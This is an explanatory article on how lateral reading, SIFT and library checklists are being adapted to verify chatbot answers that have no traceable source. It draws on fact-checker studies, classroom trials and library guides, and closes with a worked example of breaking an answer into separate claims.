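# Checking chatbot answers that have no traceable source: how lateral reading is adapted to AI output

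## Lateral reading, and what a chatbot answer leaves out

Lateral reading is a way of judging an unfamiliar web page by leaving it after a few seconds and opening new browser tabs to find out what other people have written about its publisher and claims. Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew of Stanford University described the technique in 2017 after watching professional fact-checkers work. Schools, universities and libraries now teach it widely, often through SIFT, a four-step routine that the educator Mike Caulfield developed for students.

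Lateral reading usually starts from the name of a website, organisation or author. Chatbots such as ChatGPT often give answers without one. Someone who asks when a law took effect may get a fluent paragraph with no link, byline or publisher. Librarians and educators therefore advise readers to check the claim rather than the source, because readers can still search for an unattributed claim. Their advice borrows heavily from research on web pages.

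### What the fact-checkers did

*Lateral Reading* (Wineburg and McGrew, 2017) reports on a study of 45 people: 10 historians with doctorates who taught at colleges in California and Washington state, 10 fact-checkers from news and political fact-checking organisations, and 25 first-year undergraduates at Stanford. The researchers chose historians because their work involves questioning sources. Each participant spent about 45 minutes at a laptop, thinking aloud while using live websites, and everyone was reminded that they could leave a page and search elsewhere. The working paper covers three of the six tasks.

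For one task, participants read two articles about bullying and said which site was more reliable. One came from the American Academy of Pediatrics, the world's largest professional body of paediatricians, with 64,000 members. The other came from the American College of Pediatricians, a group of perhaps 200 to 500 members that split from the Academy in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples. Every fact-checker preferred the Academy. Five of the historians could not decide, and 60% of the students chose the College. One checker looked at the College's page for eight seconds, searched for the organisation's name, and read about the split on Wikipedia before returning to the article.

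Another task used minimumwage.com, which carried an article warning against higher wages. The site belongs to the Employment Policies Institute, which presents itself as a nonprofit research organisation. Berman and Company, a public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels, is behind the institute, but neither website discloses this. One checker spent six seconds on the article, found the institute's name on the "About" page, read the institute's description of itself and called it "profoundly not helpful". She then searched for the institute, skipped the first four results, and within about two minutes had found a reporter's account of visiting its address and seeing no sign of an office.

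In the remaining task, participants had five minutes to find out who had paid the legal costs of nine California students who sued over teacher tenure. Students named the backer fastest, reversing the usual order, but many took the name from a partisan site and stopped there. Fact-checkers read down the search results before clicking anything, a habit that Wineburg and McGrew call click restraint, and then confirmed the name in a second source.

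| Mean result | Fact-checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement of the College's site (out of 2) | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.16 |
| Time before leaving the College's page, among those who left | 32 s | 88 s | 100 s |
| Judgement of minimumwage.com, before any hint (out of 4) | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0.52 |
| Share who found the public relations firm | 100% | 60% | 40% |
| Quality of the answer about the lawsuit (out of 4) | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
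| Time to name the lawsuit's backer | 2 min 8 s | 2 min 1 s | 1 min 42 s |

Wineburg and McGrew contrast lateral reading with vertical reading, in which a person stays on the page and weighs its design, domain name, tone and references. Most of the historians read vertically, and they did it well. Seven of the ten remarked on the list of references under the College's article, and several said it made them trust the site more. The references included real journals but didn't show who had written the article or why.

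Wineburg and McGrew call their study of 45 people exploratory, and they concede that a larger sample might have given different results. Two of the ten historians worked much as the fact-checkers did. The comparison also doesn't isolate lateral reading as the cause of the fact-checkers' better answers, because they also knew far more about online sources and search engines. One historian tried to read laterally, but she typed the name of minimumwage.com as separate words and got a page of results from the organisation she was investigating. Wineburg and McGrew later published the research in *Teachers College Record* as *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise*.

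### The four moves

Caulfield turned these habits into a method that teachers could cover in a few lessons. His 2017 textbook, *Web Literacy for Student Fact-Checkers*, set out "four moves and a habit", and the project page *SIFT* dates the current acronym to a blog post of June 2019. The S stands for stop, which means pausing before reading further or sharing. The I stands for investigate the source, by finding out what others know about it, and the F for find better coverage, by looking for what others know about the claim. The T stands for trace, which means following a claim, quotation or image back to its original context.

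Caulfield meant SIFT to replace checklists, especially the CRAAP test, which has students rate a page for currency, relevance, authority, accuracy and purpose. He argued that such lists descend from the criteria librarians used to choose items for a collection, and that they work poorly on the open web. Unlike a checklist, which keeps the reader on the page, SIFT sends the reader away from it, often for less than 30 seconds.

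Caulfield and Wineburg's 2023 book, *Verified*, uses a slightly different set of three. According to an Oregon State University blog post, readers should gather the context of the source, the context of the claim and "the context of you", meaning their own expertise and reasons for finding the claim attractive. That list omits the claim's origin, though tracing it remains a move in SIFT. A postscript to the book defends using the method on machine-written text, and Caulfield has since revised SIFT with chatbots in mind.

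### Whether students can learn it

Observing experts shows what skilled people do, but not whether teachers can pass the skill on. Three North American studies provide evidence on that question.

The Stanford group ran a field study in Lincoln, Nebraska, public schools in spring 2019. According to Andrews (2022), in *It doesn't take long to learn how to spot misinformation online*, about 500 students in a required government course at the district's six high schools took part. Half followed the usual curriculum, and the other half had six 50-minute lessons on evaluating online sources, taught by their regular teachers. The abstract of the resulting journal article, *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet*, describes the analysis as cluster-randomized, meaning that whole groups rather than individual students were randomly assigned.

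The supplement to *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet*, by Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues, includes a sample lesson in which the teacher shows the Against Malaria Foundation's website, which is plain, looks rather amateurish and asks for donations in red tabs. Students search elsewhere and find that independent evaluators rate the charity highly. They then do the same with a post by a doctor with over 280,000 followers, and learn that US regulators had warned him about illegal health claims. Lincoln Public Schools' *Stanford study is latest LPS effort to teach digital citizenship* describes a similar malaria lesson in a senior class. The lesson is good partly because it shows that lateral reading can raise trust in a source as well as lower it.

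Andrews reports that students who took the lessons scored about twice as high afterwards as before, but still earned only half the available points. Wineburg (2023), in *Students Are Easily Duped Online. We Can Teach Them Better*, puts the result more strongly, as a near doubling in the ability to make wise choices "compared with peers in regular classrooms". The doubling Andrews reports is instead relative to the students' own scores before the lessons.

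College students improved too, though unevenly. *Improving college students' fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction* (Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues, 2021) reports a test of a curriculum from the Digital Polarization Initiative, a programme across eleven US colleges and universities. The curriculum taught the older version of Caulfield's moves, and Caulfield co-wrote the paper. At one urban public university, four instructors each taught at least one section of a civics course with the curriculum and at least one without it. The 136 students in the sections with the curriculum spent six class meetings on it and had three online assignments. The comparison sections had 94 students.

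Students judged four pieces of online content before and after the lessons and explained their reasoning. Coders scored each response from 0 to 4, giving 4 only to students who had searched elsewhere and reached the right verdict. The taught group's average rose from 1.21 to 2.22, while the comparison group's fell from 1.22 to 1.15. Taught students earned the top mark on about one problem in four, and 39% of them never earned it. Success ranged from 14% on problems about the source of evidence to 44% on fake news stories.

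Students' own reports were a poor guide to what they did. Before any teaching, they said they used lateral reading strategies between "sometimes" and "often", but only 7% read laterally and reached a correct verdict on at least one problem. Surveys that ask people whether they check things online therefore deserve some suspicion.

CIVIX tested its school programme, CTRL-F, in a much larger Canadian study of students in grades 7 to 12 during the 2020/21 school year. CIVIX's *The Evidence* reports that 2,324 students took part, and that they read laterally 11% of the time before the programme and 59% of the time a week after it. Mentions of relevant context in their answers to true-or-false questions rose from 9% to 50%. A further test six weeks after the programme found no loss of lateral reading.

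Those percentages compare the same students before and after instruction, so on their own they cannot rule out other causes. The journal article by Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues, *Instruction Increases Canadian Students' Preference for and Use of Lateral Reading Strategies*, also compares taught students with a control group. Of the 2,278 students in the study, 316 were in classes that the researchers could match with 287 untaught students of the same teachers. The taught students used lateral reading more than the controls. The delayed test covered 994 students, fewer than half of the total.

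The *SIFT* project page lists a 2025 study by Pimentel, Richey and colleagues in which strategy lessons for 12- to 14-year-olds brought little improvement or made things worse, because the pupils grew more sceptical of all news, including accurate news. The page also cites research in *Nature* which found that searching can increase belief in a false story when low-quality sites dominate the results, so lateral reading depends on reliable sources being available.

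The Lincoln, college and Canadian studies tested students on websites, posts, images, videos and articles, but not on chatbot answers. All three were run before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. They support the conclusion that a few hours of teaching makes students more likely to leave a page and look up who is behind it. Trials involving chatbots came later, and there are fewer of them.

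### How a chatbot composes an answer

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that learns statistical patterns from a very large body of text. During training, the program predicts the next word or word fragment in a passage, compares its prediction with the actual text, and adjusts billions of internal numbers to make its predictions slightly better. Developers then train it further on examples of helpful conversation. The finished model consists of those numbers and doesn't include a library of the original documents that it could open and cite.

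When a user types a question, the model calculates how likely each possible next fragment of text is, picks one, adds it to the answer and repeats until the answer is complete. The choice usually involves some chance, so the same question can produce different wording. The University of Maryland's *How AI-Based Tools Work*, a library teaching module, lists this among the basic facts a student should know about ChatGPT.

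A chatbot is nearly always right about a fact that appears in thousands of texts, such as the capital of France, because it has learned strong patterns for it. For a rarer fact, such as the year a small town rebuilt its bridge, the patterns may be enough only to produce a plausible year, which can be wrong even though the sentence reads just as well. Since the answer draws on patterns from countless texts, there is generally no single page that a reader could name as its source. A reader who looks up OpenAI will learn who built the system, but very little about whether the bridge date is correct.

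When a chatbot searches the web, the software turns the question into one or more search queries, sends them to a search engine, and gives the model text from the results along with the question before it writes an answer. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT may also use saved details about a user when it rewrites a query, so a vegan in San Francisco who asks for nearby restaurants may get a search for vegan ones. ChatGPT may also use an approximate location. Two people who type the same question can therefore get answers based on different pages.

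A chatbot with web search gives the reader real pages with publishers to investigate, which is what lateral reading was designed for. But the answer may not match those pages, because the model still writes it and can misrepresent a page, merge two of them, or add a detail that none of them contains.

### Answers with no source, with references from memory, and with links

A reader needs to know which of these she has before checking an answer, because the check starts in a different place for each.

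An unsourced answer gives no link or reference, so the reader has no publisher to investigate and can only search for the claims themselves.

Supplied references are the titles, authors and citations that a chatbot gives, and it can give them without having looked anything up. It then composes them from patterns, as it does the rest of its text. Academic citations have a very regular form, so a model can easily produce one with a plausible title, a real researcher's name and a suitable journal. Sometimes the work exists, but sometimes the reference is fabricated. References can persuade even people who handle them professionally, as the College's list of real journal references did when it reassured the historians.

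Retrieved sources are pages the chatbot found by searching while it composed the answer. Chatbots normally show them as links beside a sentence or in a panel. If a link opens, the page exists, and the reader can then check who publishes it and whether it supports the sentence next to the link.

A single chatbot answer can mix claims based on a search with claims from the model's memory. It may link some sentences and not others, or recommend a book from memory below a paragraph based on a search. Even a web address written out in the text can come from memory. It is safer to judge separately whether each claim has a source, since a link beside one sentence may not support the sentences around it.

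### How often ChatGPT searches

Measurements of ChatGPT do not show that unsourced answers are disappearing, even though many current chatbots can search the web. These measurements differ widely.

Graphite's *Five Percent* reports that 58% of ChatGPT's responses showed evidence of a search when the researchers let the system choose whether to search. They collected the responses between 31 July and 5 August 2026, using informational prompts that compared named things. cloro's *ChatGPT Grounding Study*, also from August 2026, used 100 prompts across ten countries and did not force a search either. ChatGPT searched in 268 of 310 responses to commercial prompts (86.5%) and in 3 of 324 responses to informational prompts (0.9%).

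Both sets of researchers call their low- and middle-scoring prompts informational, so 58% and 0.9% look hard to reconcile. The most likely explanation is the wording of the questions. A request to compare two named things may resemble shopping and call for current details, unlike a request to explain a concept. If cloro's split holds more generally, it is awkward for students, who mostly ask for explanations. But cloro is a vendor, its informational set held only 50 prompts, and 231 of its 865 attempts failed to return a usable response.

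Older figures vary just as much. Hospitality Today's *ChatGPT performs a search in nearly one-third of prompts* (2025) reports that the marketing agency Nectiv found ChatGPT searched for 31% of prompts. MediaPost's *Search fills the gaps for AI chat* cites data from the marketing software company Semrush, in which the share of sessions with search enabled ranged from 15% to 66.3% and fell every month from November 2025 to February 2026. SISTRIX's *ChatGPT Using Web Searches Less Frequently* (undated) reports that the share of responses that used web search fell from over 15% to under 2.5% within two weeks, at least for people using the app without an account.

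Most of this research serves companies that want chatbots to mention their products, and the choice of prompts often reflects that. All of it concerns ChatGPT, so it provides little evidence about rival chatbots such as Claude or Gemini. The figures consistently show that whether an answer comes with links depends on the type of question, the month and the kind of account, so a person cannot infer it from the product's name.

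Users can ask for a search, but Graphite points out that they have to open a menu to select the option, and that people mostly stay with the default. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT search for Enterprise and Edu*, ChatGPT will not search the web, even when a user tells it to, if their school or company has switched search off. If a student on such an account asks for sources, any references ChatGPT gives will not have come from a web search.

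## Whether to check the source or the claim

Most students learn to evaluate information with a checklist, and most questions on the common checklists are about the information's source. Libraries now offer many such lists for AI output. Yang and Lackie (2026), in *Teaching Students to Doubt the Machine*, surveyed 80 library websites and named 16 approaches, from the older CRAAP test to newer ones such as VALID-AI and EXAM. They concluded that the traditional rubrics for internet resources may be outdated for AI-generated content and that libraries need to improve them.

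That cautious "may" suits the evidence, because Yang and Lackie list the approaches without counting how many libraries use each one, and CRAAP is the only checklist they tried on chatbots. Other surveys also suggest that library advice is uneven. Ziv and Bene, in *Preparing College Students for a Digital Age*, randomly sampled 50 universities and found that nearly all told students to judge online information by reading it closely, the habit that lateral reading replaces. Solomon, Baydoun and Samarakoon, in *Advancing AI Literacy*, examined 102 AI guides at leading US research universities and found that many left out topics such as bias and the ethics of using AI. *Generative AI and Academic Library Guides* (2026), a student's study of about 1,000 guides, reports that they explain what AI is more than they teach people how to use it.

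### Trying the checklists on an unsourced answer

Suppose a chatbot says, without a link or reference, that a small town rebuilt its bridge in 1931. A student could try to check that claim with any of four well-known lists.

| Checklist | Questions with no answer | Questions whose answers help little | Questions that still help |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAAP | Author, credentials, contact details, publication date, origin of the information | Spelling, tone, peer review, purpose | Relevance, level, whether another source confirms the information |
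| RADAR | Author, credentials, date | Appearance, reason for writing | Relevance and, in some versions, confirmation by another source |
| ROBOT | Details that the developer keeps secret | Owner, aims, bias and type of the AI system | None about the individual answer |
| SIFT | Who is behind the source | None | Stopping, finding better coverage and, with more effort, tracing the claim |

CRAAP comes from the Meriam Library at California State University, Chico, whose *Evaluating Information* (2010) lists its 25 questions. Five concern authority: the author, the author's credentials and qualifications, contact details and the web address. The student can't answer any of these for the bridge sentence. She could name OpenAI as the publisher, but nobody at OpenAI researched the bridge.

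Currency fails in a similar way. The chatbot wrote the sentence a moment ago, but that doesn't tell her how old the information is. The University of Utah's *Evaluating Information* keeps CRAAP for AI output and tells students to compare time-sensitive claims with current sources because training data has a cutoff date. That warning is useful for tax rates but doesn't help with a bridge from 1931. Students who follow the advice are also already checking the claim rather than its source.

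The questions about purpose can be partly answered, since a company runs the chatbot to make money. That motive might matter if the chatbot were recommending a product, but it wouldn't explain a wrong date.

The list has six questions under accuracy. One asks where the information comes from, which the student can't answer, and another asks whether it was reviewed, which she already knows it wasn't. She can check the spelling and tone, but a chatbot writes false sentences as smoothly as true ones. The useful question is whether she can verify the information in another source or from her own knowledge, and it is 18th on a list of 25.

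RADAR stands for relevance, authority, date, appearance and reason for writing. Ashland University's *RADAR Method* is a worksheet that starts with blank lines for the title, author, publication and year, all of which would stay blank for the bridge sentence. The worksheet has no question about whether another source confirms the information. Simon Fraser University Library's *RADAR method of evaluating sources* includes that question under appearance. Students taught from different RADAR guides could therefore differ on whether to look anything up.

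Shorter lists have the same weakness. The University at Buffalo's *Generative AI information and tools* suggests using the ACT test (authority, currency and truth) on generative AI. Only the truth question, which again means verifying the information elsewhere, works for an unsourced answer. Georgian College's *Generative AI Literacy* says that the usual principles still apply, but that some questions are harder to answer because the process behind an AI answer isn't public.

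Yang and Lackie reached much the same verdict on CRAAP. They asked five chatbots whether China could have defeated Japan in the Second World War without American help, then asked for sources. Gemini at first described general historical knowledge and named three books only after a second request. Copilot gave titles straight away and then five full citations. Claude gave none, saying it couldn't tell which documents had informed its answer. Yang and Lackie concluded that such answers have no author and no date beyond the training cutoff, and that purpose isn't relevant. They still allow CRAAP when a chatbot provides links.

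The book titles show how a checklist can mislead. Gemini and Copilot both named a history of the war by Rana Mitter. A student could use the CRAAP checklist to rate Mitter's book highly, but that rating would not cover the chatbot's answer. She would have to read the book to learn whether Mitter agrees with the chatbot.

### Judging the tool and judging the answer

Yang and Lackie list three things a student might evaluate: the AI tool, the claims it makes and the sources it uses. Libraries often confuse evaluating the tool with evaluating its claims when they recommend ROBOT, which stands for reliability, objective, bias, ownership and type.

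Sandy Hervieux and Amanda Wheatley of McGill University published ROBOT in 2020, more than two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to McGill University's *Artificial Intelligence*, they made it for people who read about AI applications, especially in the news, and want to judge whether a technology is legitimate. ROBOT's questions cover who owns the technology, what it is for, what might bias it, and how much information its developer makes available.

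A student can answer many of these questions about ChatGPT, but her answers will be the same whether ChatGPT gave her the right date for the bridge or the wrong one. ROBOT can help her decide whether to use a tool, or how much to rely on it for a certain kind of question, but it can't help her tell a true sentence from a false one in the same paragraph.

Several institutions use ROBOT to evaluate AI output anyway. The College for Creative Studies' *ROBOT Critical AI Framework* presents it as a way to evaluate any AI-generated response, and Southern Cross University in Australia recommends it to students evaluating information from generative AI. UC Davis Library offers a reworded version of the questions for assessing both the use and the output of AI tools. SUNY Oneonta stays closer to the original purpose and suggests ROBOT for information about AI. The University of Western Australia separates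 the two uses most clearly, recommending ROBOT for the tool and other tests, including CRAAP, for the output.

Newer lists can combine checks on the source and the claim in one acronym. Reagan, Coates and Swaringen (2025), in *Your Information ZODIAC*, propose six headings for first-year students: zooming in, other opinions, dataset, intent, authenticity and consistency. Dataset and intent are about the AI system. The "other opinions" heading can lead a student to someone outside the chat who knows the subject, so it is probably the most useful of the six for an unsourced answer.

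### Whether SIFT depends on having a source

Joel Blechinger, a librarian at Mount Royal University in Canada, doubts that SIFT does better than the checklists, although Caulfield's design, which is meant to get readers off the page, should give it an advantage. *Reflections on Information Literacy in the ChatGPT Era* (Blechinger, 2023) responds to a college library guide that told students to check ChatGPT by lateral reading, for example by looking for a Wikipedia entry on the topic. He calls this worthwhile practical advice but thinks it hides the main difficulty, which is that ChatGPT "is not a discrete source". He argues that SIFT, and lateral reading in particular, relies heavily on context about a source.

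His objection affects the four moves differently. Stopping is as easy with a chatbot answer as with a web page. Caulfield (2019) told readers in *SIFT (The Four Moves)* to pause and ask what they knew about the reputation of both the website and the claim. A reader of a chatbot answer can still ask about the claim.

Investigating the source is where Blechinger is right, because an unsourced answer leaves the reader with nothing useful to investigate.

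Readers can find better coverage of a claim without having the original source. In 2019, Caulfield gave the example of an article from a "Save the Koalas Foundation" announcing that koalas had just gone extinct. He suggested that the reader might do best to ignore the foundation and look for trusted reporting on koalas, or scan several sources to see what experts think. The reader could do the same if a chatbot had made the claim.

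Tracing a claim is harder without a source, though often still possible. UC Irvine Libraries point out that information made by people leaves a trail that others can check, while an algorithm generates AI output directly in response to a prompt. An unsourced answer gives the reader no link to follow, but if it contains a quotation or an unusual figure, she can search for that and may find a source to trace back from.

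Blechinger's argument therefore rules out one of SIFT's moves and makes another harder, so more of SIFT remains usable than he suggests. His argument applies more strongly to lateral reading as Wineburg and McGrew first described it, since their fact-checkers mostly researched organisations. He is also right that readers lose something. The fact-checker who traced minimumwage.com to a public relations firm learned why the site existed, and could read every other article on it with that in mind. A student who confirms the date a chatbot gives for a bridge still has to check the chatbot's next sentence separately.

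Blechinger suggests that lateral reading might in future mean reading about the models. He cites research in which ChatGPT produced far more toxic text when assigned personas, tests that found gender and racial bias in the performance reviews it wrote, and reporting on Kenyan workers who earned less than two dollars an hour labelling graphic text for OpenAI. These are good reasons to think about whether and how to use ChatGPT, but like ROBOT, they are about the tool and wouldn't help anyone check the claim about the bridge.

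### Who can confirm it

When a chatbot answer has no traceable source, several library guides change the question students ask. Kalamazoo College's *AI Toolkit* teaches students to ask "who can confirm this information?" instead of who is behind it, and to judge the claims rather than the source.

The guide's example is an essay ChatGPT wrote about Jim Henson, the creator of the Muppets, as an undergraduate at Ohio State University. Henson went to the University of Maryland, but the prompt contained the mistake and ChatGPT repeated it. In the essay, Henson joins Ohio State's puppetry club and is encouraged by a drama professor there, Dr. Richard Lederer. A quick search turned up no such professor at either university. The only well-known Richard Lederer it found was a writer and linguist with no apparent connection to Henson.

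A student who asked who was behind the essay would have found only OpenAI. If she asked who could confirm it, she would look for a biography of Henson or a trace of the professor, and either could expose an error. The new question works even when the mistake began with the student, as it did here.

The University of Nevada, Reno's *Evaluating AI sources* has almost the same question, with "verify" in place of "confirm", and credits some of its content to the University of Maryland. Kalamazoo's instructions send students to "UMD Discover", a Maryland search tool, so they probably come from Maryland too. The agreement between these guides therefore shows that Maryland's wording spread, not that several libraries arrived at the idea separately.

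Librarians at Wake Forest University describe a similar move from source-focused to claim-focused evaluation in ZSR Library's 2026 post *Evaluating Output in the AI Era*, and call it one of the biggest shifts in their thinking. The post is about an information course in which they taught nearly 320 students the previous academic year. They used to assume that students would struggle to find enough scholarly material. They now assume that students will find too much, too easily, and will trust it or struggle when answers conflict. When they ask students which skills their generation needs, the most common answers are verification, evaluation and synthesis.

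They add that checking a claim often means looking for it in reputable, identifiable sources. A student with an unsourced answer doesn't have to judge where it came from, but she still has to decide whether to trust the page that seems to confirm it. A student who never learned to investigate a publisher will find the claim-first method hard too.

### The mail carrier

Caulfield gives a different reason for starting with the claim. He has argued for years that people waste time investigating whoever happened to pass a claim on to them. His example in *How “News Literacy” Gets the Web Wrong* (Caulfield, 2017) was a post on the liberal site Daily Kos, written under the pseudonym Hunter, about a $50,000 fee for Donald Trump Jr.'s appearance at an event in Paris. The first paragraph linked to the *Wall Street Journal*, which had done the original reporting, but students with years of training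 in close reading would ask who Hunter was, who owned the site and whether the spelling was good. Caulfield compared researching Hunter to getting a dubious letter and spending 20 minutes fact-checking the mailman.

In 2017, skipping the mail carrier, or whoever passed the claim along, led the reader to another source. She followed Hunter's link and then looked into the *Journal*. In *Go Upstream to Find the Source*, Caulfield (2017) gives the same advice about a story that the Blaze, a news site, repeated from the Daily Dot. He saw no point in evaluating the Blaze's page and told readers to start with the Daily Dot.

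By 2026 Caulfield had gone further. In *A SIFT Rebuild (in progress)*, he argues that nearly everyone who passes on a claim online now merely delivers it, like a mail carrier, so readers should "start with the claim, every time". He blames this change on platforms that demote posts containing links, publishers that charge for access, and short videos that rarely show where their information comes from. If someone in front of a map announces that a closure of the Strait of Hormuz will cause a helium shortage and ruin the AI economy, Caulfield would not look into who the speaker is, but would check whether the closure would cause a shortage of chips.

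Caulfield's evidence comes from a study he led of Twitter posts about the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. Over three days, the six news organisations with the most subscribers drew 112 million views with 298 posts. Seven accounts that existed only on Twitter, almost all of them sharing unsourced information, drew 1.6 billion views with 1,834 posts, about 14 times as many views in total and more than twice as many per post. The figures cover one event on one platform, and he says that on LinkedIn and Bluesky people can still find experts or links to evaluate.

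Caulfield compares people on social media to mail carriers, and the comparison only partly fits a chatbot. Like a mail carrier, a chatbot has no reporting or expertise of its own for a reader to look up. But a chatbot writes the message instead of delivering someone else's. It may garble a claim that someone made, or produce one that nobody ever made, like the story of Dr. Lederer. This is another reason to start with the claim, though a reader who looks for its original source may not find one.

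Caulfield presents his revision as a draft that he would like to test in classrooms. In it, students first put a claim into a chatbot. He notes that the revision builds partly on work that Google funded in 2025, but denies that the funding shaped his views.

### When the source is still the quicker check

Starting with the claim can waste effort. In 2019 Caulfield thought about sixty seconds was enough to find where something came from, and his 2026 draft still accepts that a Bloomberg report of a stock market plunge is probably fine. Checking a source can also cover a whole page at once, whereas claims need checking one at a time. Yang and Lackie report that students consider it impractical to verify AI output in library databases.

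Checking the source instead of the claim saves the most time on disputed questions. One fact-checker needed about two minutes to find good reason to distrust minimumwage.com. Working out whether higher minimum wages reduce employment would have taken her far longer, because she would have had to weigh a large body of research. A reader who only wants to know whether to rely on the site is better off checking the source first.

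Students writing papers also need to judge sources because they have to choose which ones to use. The Wake Forest librarians say more students are finding preprints, papers that may not have been peer reviewed, than ever before, and many don't recognise them. The librarians also warn that AI research tools summarise strong and weak studies in the same confident tone. A student could therefore rely on a badly designed study even if every claim in the summary matches a real paper.

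A bad source can still contain a partly true claim. Caulfield's 2017 article describes a student who read a Facebook post saying that more than a dozen people in Italy had died after flu vaccinations and that US health officials were now telling people not to get the vaccine. She labelled the post fiction because it didn't look reliable. The officials had given no such advice, and the vaccine hadn't caused the deaths. But Italy had suspended two batches after 12 people died, and it cleared the vaccine within days. Caulfield pieced this together from a page of search results, and judging only the Facebook post would not have revealed it.

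If ChatGPT links a sentence to a reputable publisher such as Bloomberg, the publisher's reputation applies to the linked article, not to ChatGPT's sentence. The reader can skip a long investigation of the publisher, but she still has to open the article and find the claim in it.

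## Breaking an answer into claims and choosing which to check

Readers who check claims instead of sources first have to identify the claims. One paragraph from a chatbot may contain a dozen, some right and some wrong. Several library guides share a procedure for this from the University of Maryland.

### The Maryland procedure

The University of Maryland's libraries and teaching centre built the online module *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Information Literacy*. Its page on checking, *Assess Content*, warns students that AI answers often mix truth and fiction, then gives them four steps to follow.

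Students begin by breaking the answer into specific claims they can search for, which some librarians call fractionation. In an essay about Jim Henson, as Kalamazoo College points out, ChatGPT was right that he took part in puppetry on campus but wrong about which campus. A student who judged that sentence as a whole would either accept the wrong campus or reject the correct claim about puppetry.

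Next, students open a new tab and look for support for each claim. The librarians suggest Google or Wikipedia for checking information, and Google Scholar or a library catalogue for checking whether a book or article exists. They also warn students about correct information presented in the wrong context and fake articles attributed to real authors.

Then students ask what their prompt assumed, what the AI assumed, and who knows about the topic and might see it differently. In an example from Maryland on a Kalamazoo College page, someone asked ChatGPT for an essay on the role of elephants in the University of Maryland's sports culture. It described an "Elephant Walk" before football games and claimed that elephants had helped build American railroads during the Civil War. When asked whether Maryland's sports culture involved elephants at all, ChatGPT said no and named the real mascot, a terrapin.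 Newer chatbots may handle such a prompt better, but a student is less likely to notice a false assumption that sounds sensible. It would make sense to do this before searching, because one false assumption in the prompt can make half the claims not worth looking up.

Finally, students decide what is true, misleading or wrong. They can ask the chatbot to fix its errors or read further in the sources they found. They repeat the process for every claim on the list.

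### How the steps spread

Maryland publishes its module under a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone reuse it non-commercially with credit, and many librarians have done so. Dartmouth's *Generative AI & Research* reproduces the four steps almost word for word from a Maryland page of October 2023, but leaves out the term fractionation. It adds an exercise based on an essay ChatGPT wrote about Dartmouth, in which students try to find out when Sarah Thompson, a student mentioned in the essay, graduated. Feighery's *Analyzing AI Generated Information*, a chapter in an Indiana University textbook, keeps the term and sends students to DuckDuckGo instead of Google. The Chicago School's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Tools and Resources* adds Encyclopedia Britannica and names the licence.

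Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi also uses the steps and credits Maryland, and Pace University shows students Maryland's videos. Some of the copying was less careful. St. Catherine University's *AI for Students Guide* calls fractionation "factionalization". Kalamazoo College's page warns students about the time ChatGPT presented a Texas A&M tradition as a Maryland one but never explains the example.

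Six institutions have adopted the same page, which is sensible when a library needs a guide quickly and credits the colleague who wrote it. Their adoption doesn't show that the page works, and none of the copies offers evidence that students who follow the steps catch more errors. The University of Maryland invites college students who finish the module to fill in a voluntary five-minute survey, but it reports no results there.

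### Taking one answer apart

The following answer is a constructed example. Suppose a teacher asks a chatbot how long students can concentrate, and it replies:

> Attention spans fell from 12 seconds in 2000 to 8 seconds in 2013. That is shorter than a goldfish's. Microsoft measured the decline with brain scans of 2,000 people. Smartphones caused it. Teachers should therefore change activity every few minutes.

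Each sentence makes a different kind of claim and needs a different kind of check.

| Claim | Kind | How the teacher can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Attention spans fell from 12 to 8 seconds | Number | Find a study that reports both figures, and see how the researchers measured attention |
| That is shorter than a goldfish's | Comparison | Find a figure for each species and see whether they measure the same thing |
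| Microsoft measured it with brain scans of 2,000 people | Attribution | Find the Microsoft study and read its methods |
| Smartphones caused it | Cause | Look for research that rules out other explanations |
| Teachers should change activity every few minutes | Recommendation | Check the reasons given for it, and look for trials of lessons taught that way |

The attribution is probably the quickest to check, because it only requires finding out whether Microsoft published such a study. But confirming it would show just what Microsoft reported, which could still be wrong. *TriQua* (2026), a system for scoring the accuracy of AI text, applies a similar rule to opinions. If a text reports that critics found a film thrilling, *TriQua* extracts the fact that the critics expressed a positive view.

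A search for the number will show who repeats it, but the teacher would have to trace it to its source to learn whether anyone measured it. The claim about the cause would take the longest of the five to check. Smartphones did spread between 2000 and 2013, but so did many other things, and a single web page is unlikely to establish which was responsible.

The recommendation isn't true or false, and *TriQua* leaves pure advice out of its list of facts. A teacher can't ignore the advice, because it's the part she might act on. She can still check whether the claims behind it are true and whether anyone has tried it.

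She also has to decide how finely to split the sentences. *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (2024) defines a separate claim as a single fact that can't be split further without losing meaning, is worth verifying, and makes sense without the text around it. "That is shorter than a goldfish's" fails the last test until she replaces "that" with "the human attention span". The Microsoft sentence contains at least four claims: that Microsoft ran a study, that it had 2,000 participants, that they had brain scans, and that the scans measured this decline. Someone who finds a Microsoft study with 2,000 participants could easily mark the whole sentence as verified without checking the two claims about the scans.

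Researchers don't agree on the right size for a claim. *Molecular Facts* (2024) cites a comparison in which one splitting method produced an average of 20.2 claims per biography and another produced 32.9. A sentence about an athlete who won a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships could be one claim or three. A person checking an answer in a browser only needs to separate the parts that could be wrong independently of each other.

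### The cost of checking everything

At three minutes a claim, which is realistic, a long answer with 25 claims would take 75 minutes to check. Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *U-Lens*, asked 18 people to check five statements in each of two long AI answers. Once they had chosen how to check a statement, they took 3.52 minutes on average to reach and record a verdict, or 2.65 minutes with software that explained what might be wrong. Choosing how to check it took about another minute. The participants had a relevant Wikipedia page ready to open, so readers who must find their own sources may well need longer.

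Participants still judged only 62.5% of the statements correctly with the simpler display and 72.5% with the software, a difference that could have been due to chance.

A long chatbot answer needs checking even though most of what a chatbot writes is right, because small error rates add up. If an answer makes 20 claims, each with a 95% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.95^20, or about 36%. Nearly two out of three such answers would contain at least one mistake. If each claim had a 99% chance of being right, about 18% of answers would still contain one.

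Errors are often not independent. In the Henson essay, one false premise in the prompt put several details in the wrong place. When errors cluster like that but the average is still one wrong claim in 20, more answers are entirely right and the bad ones contain several mistakes each. If an answer has exactly one error among its 20 claims, a reader who checks five at random has a 25% chance of finding it.

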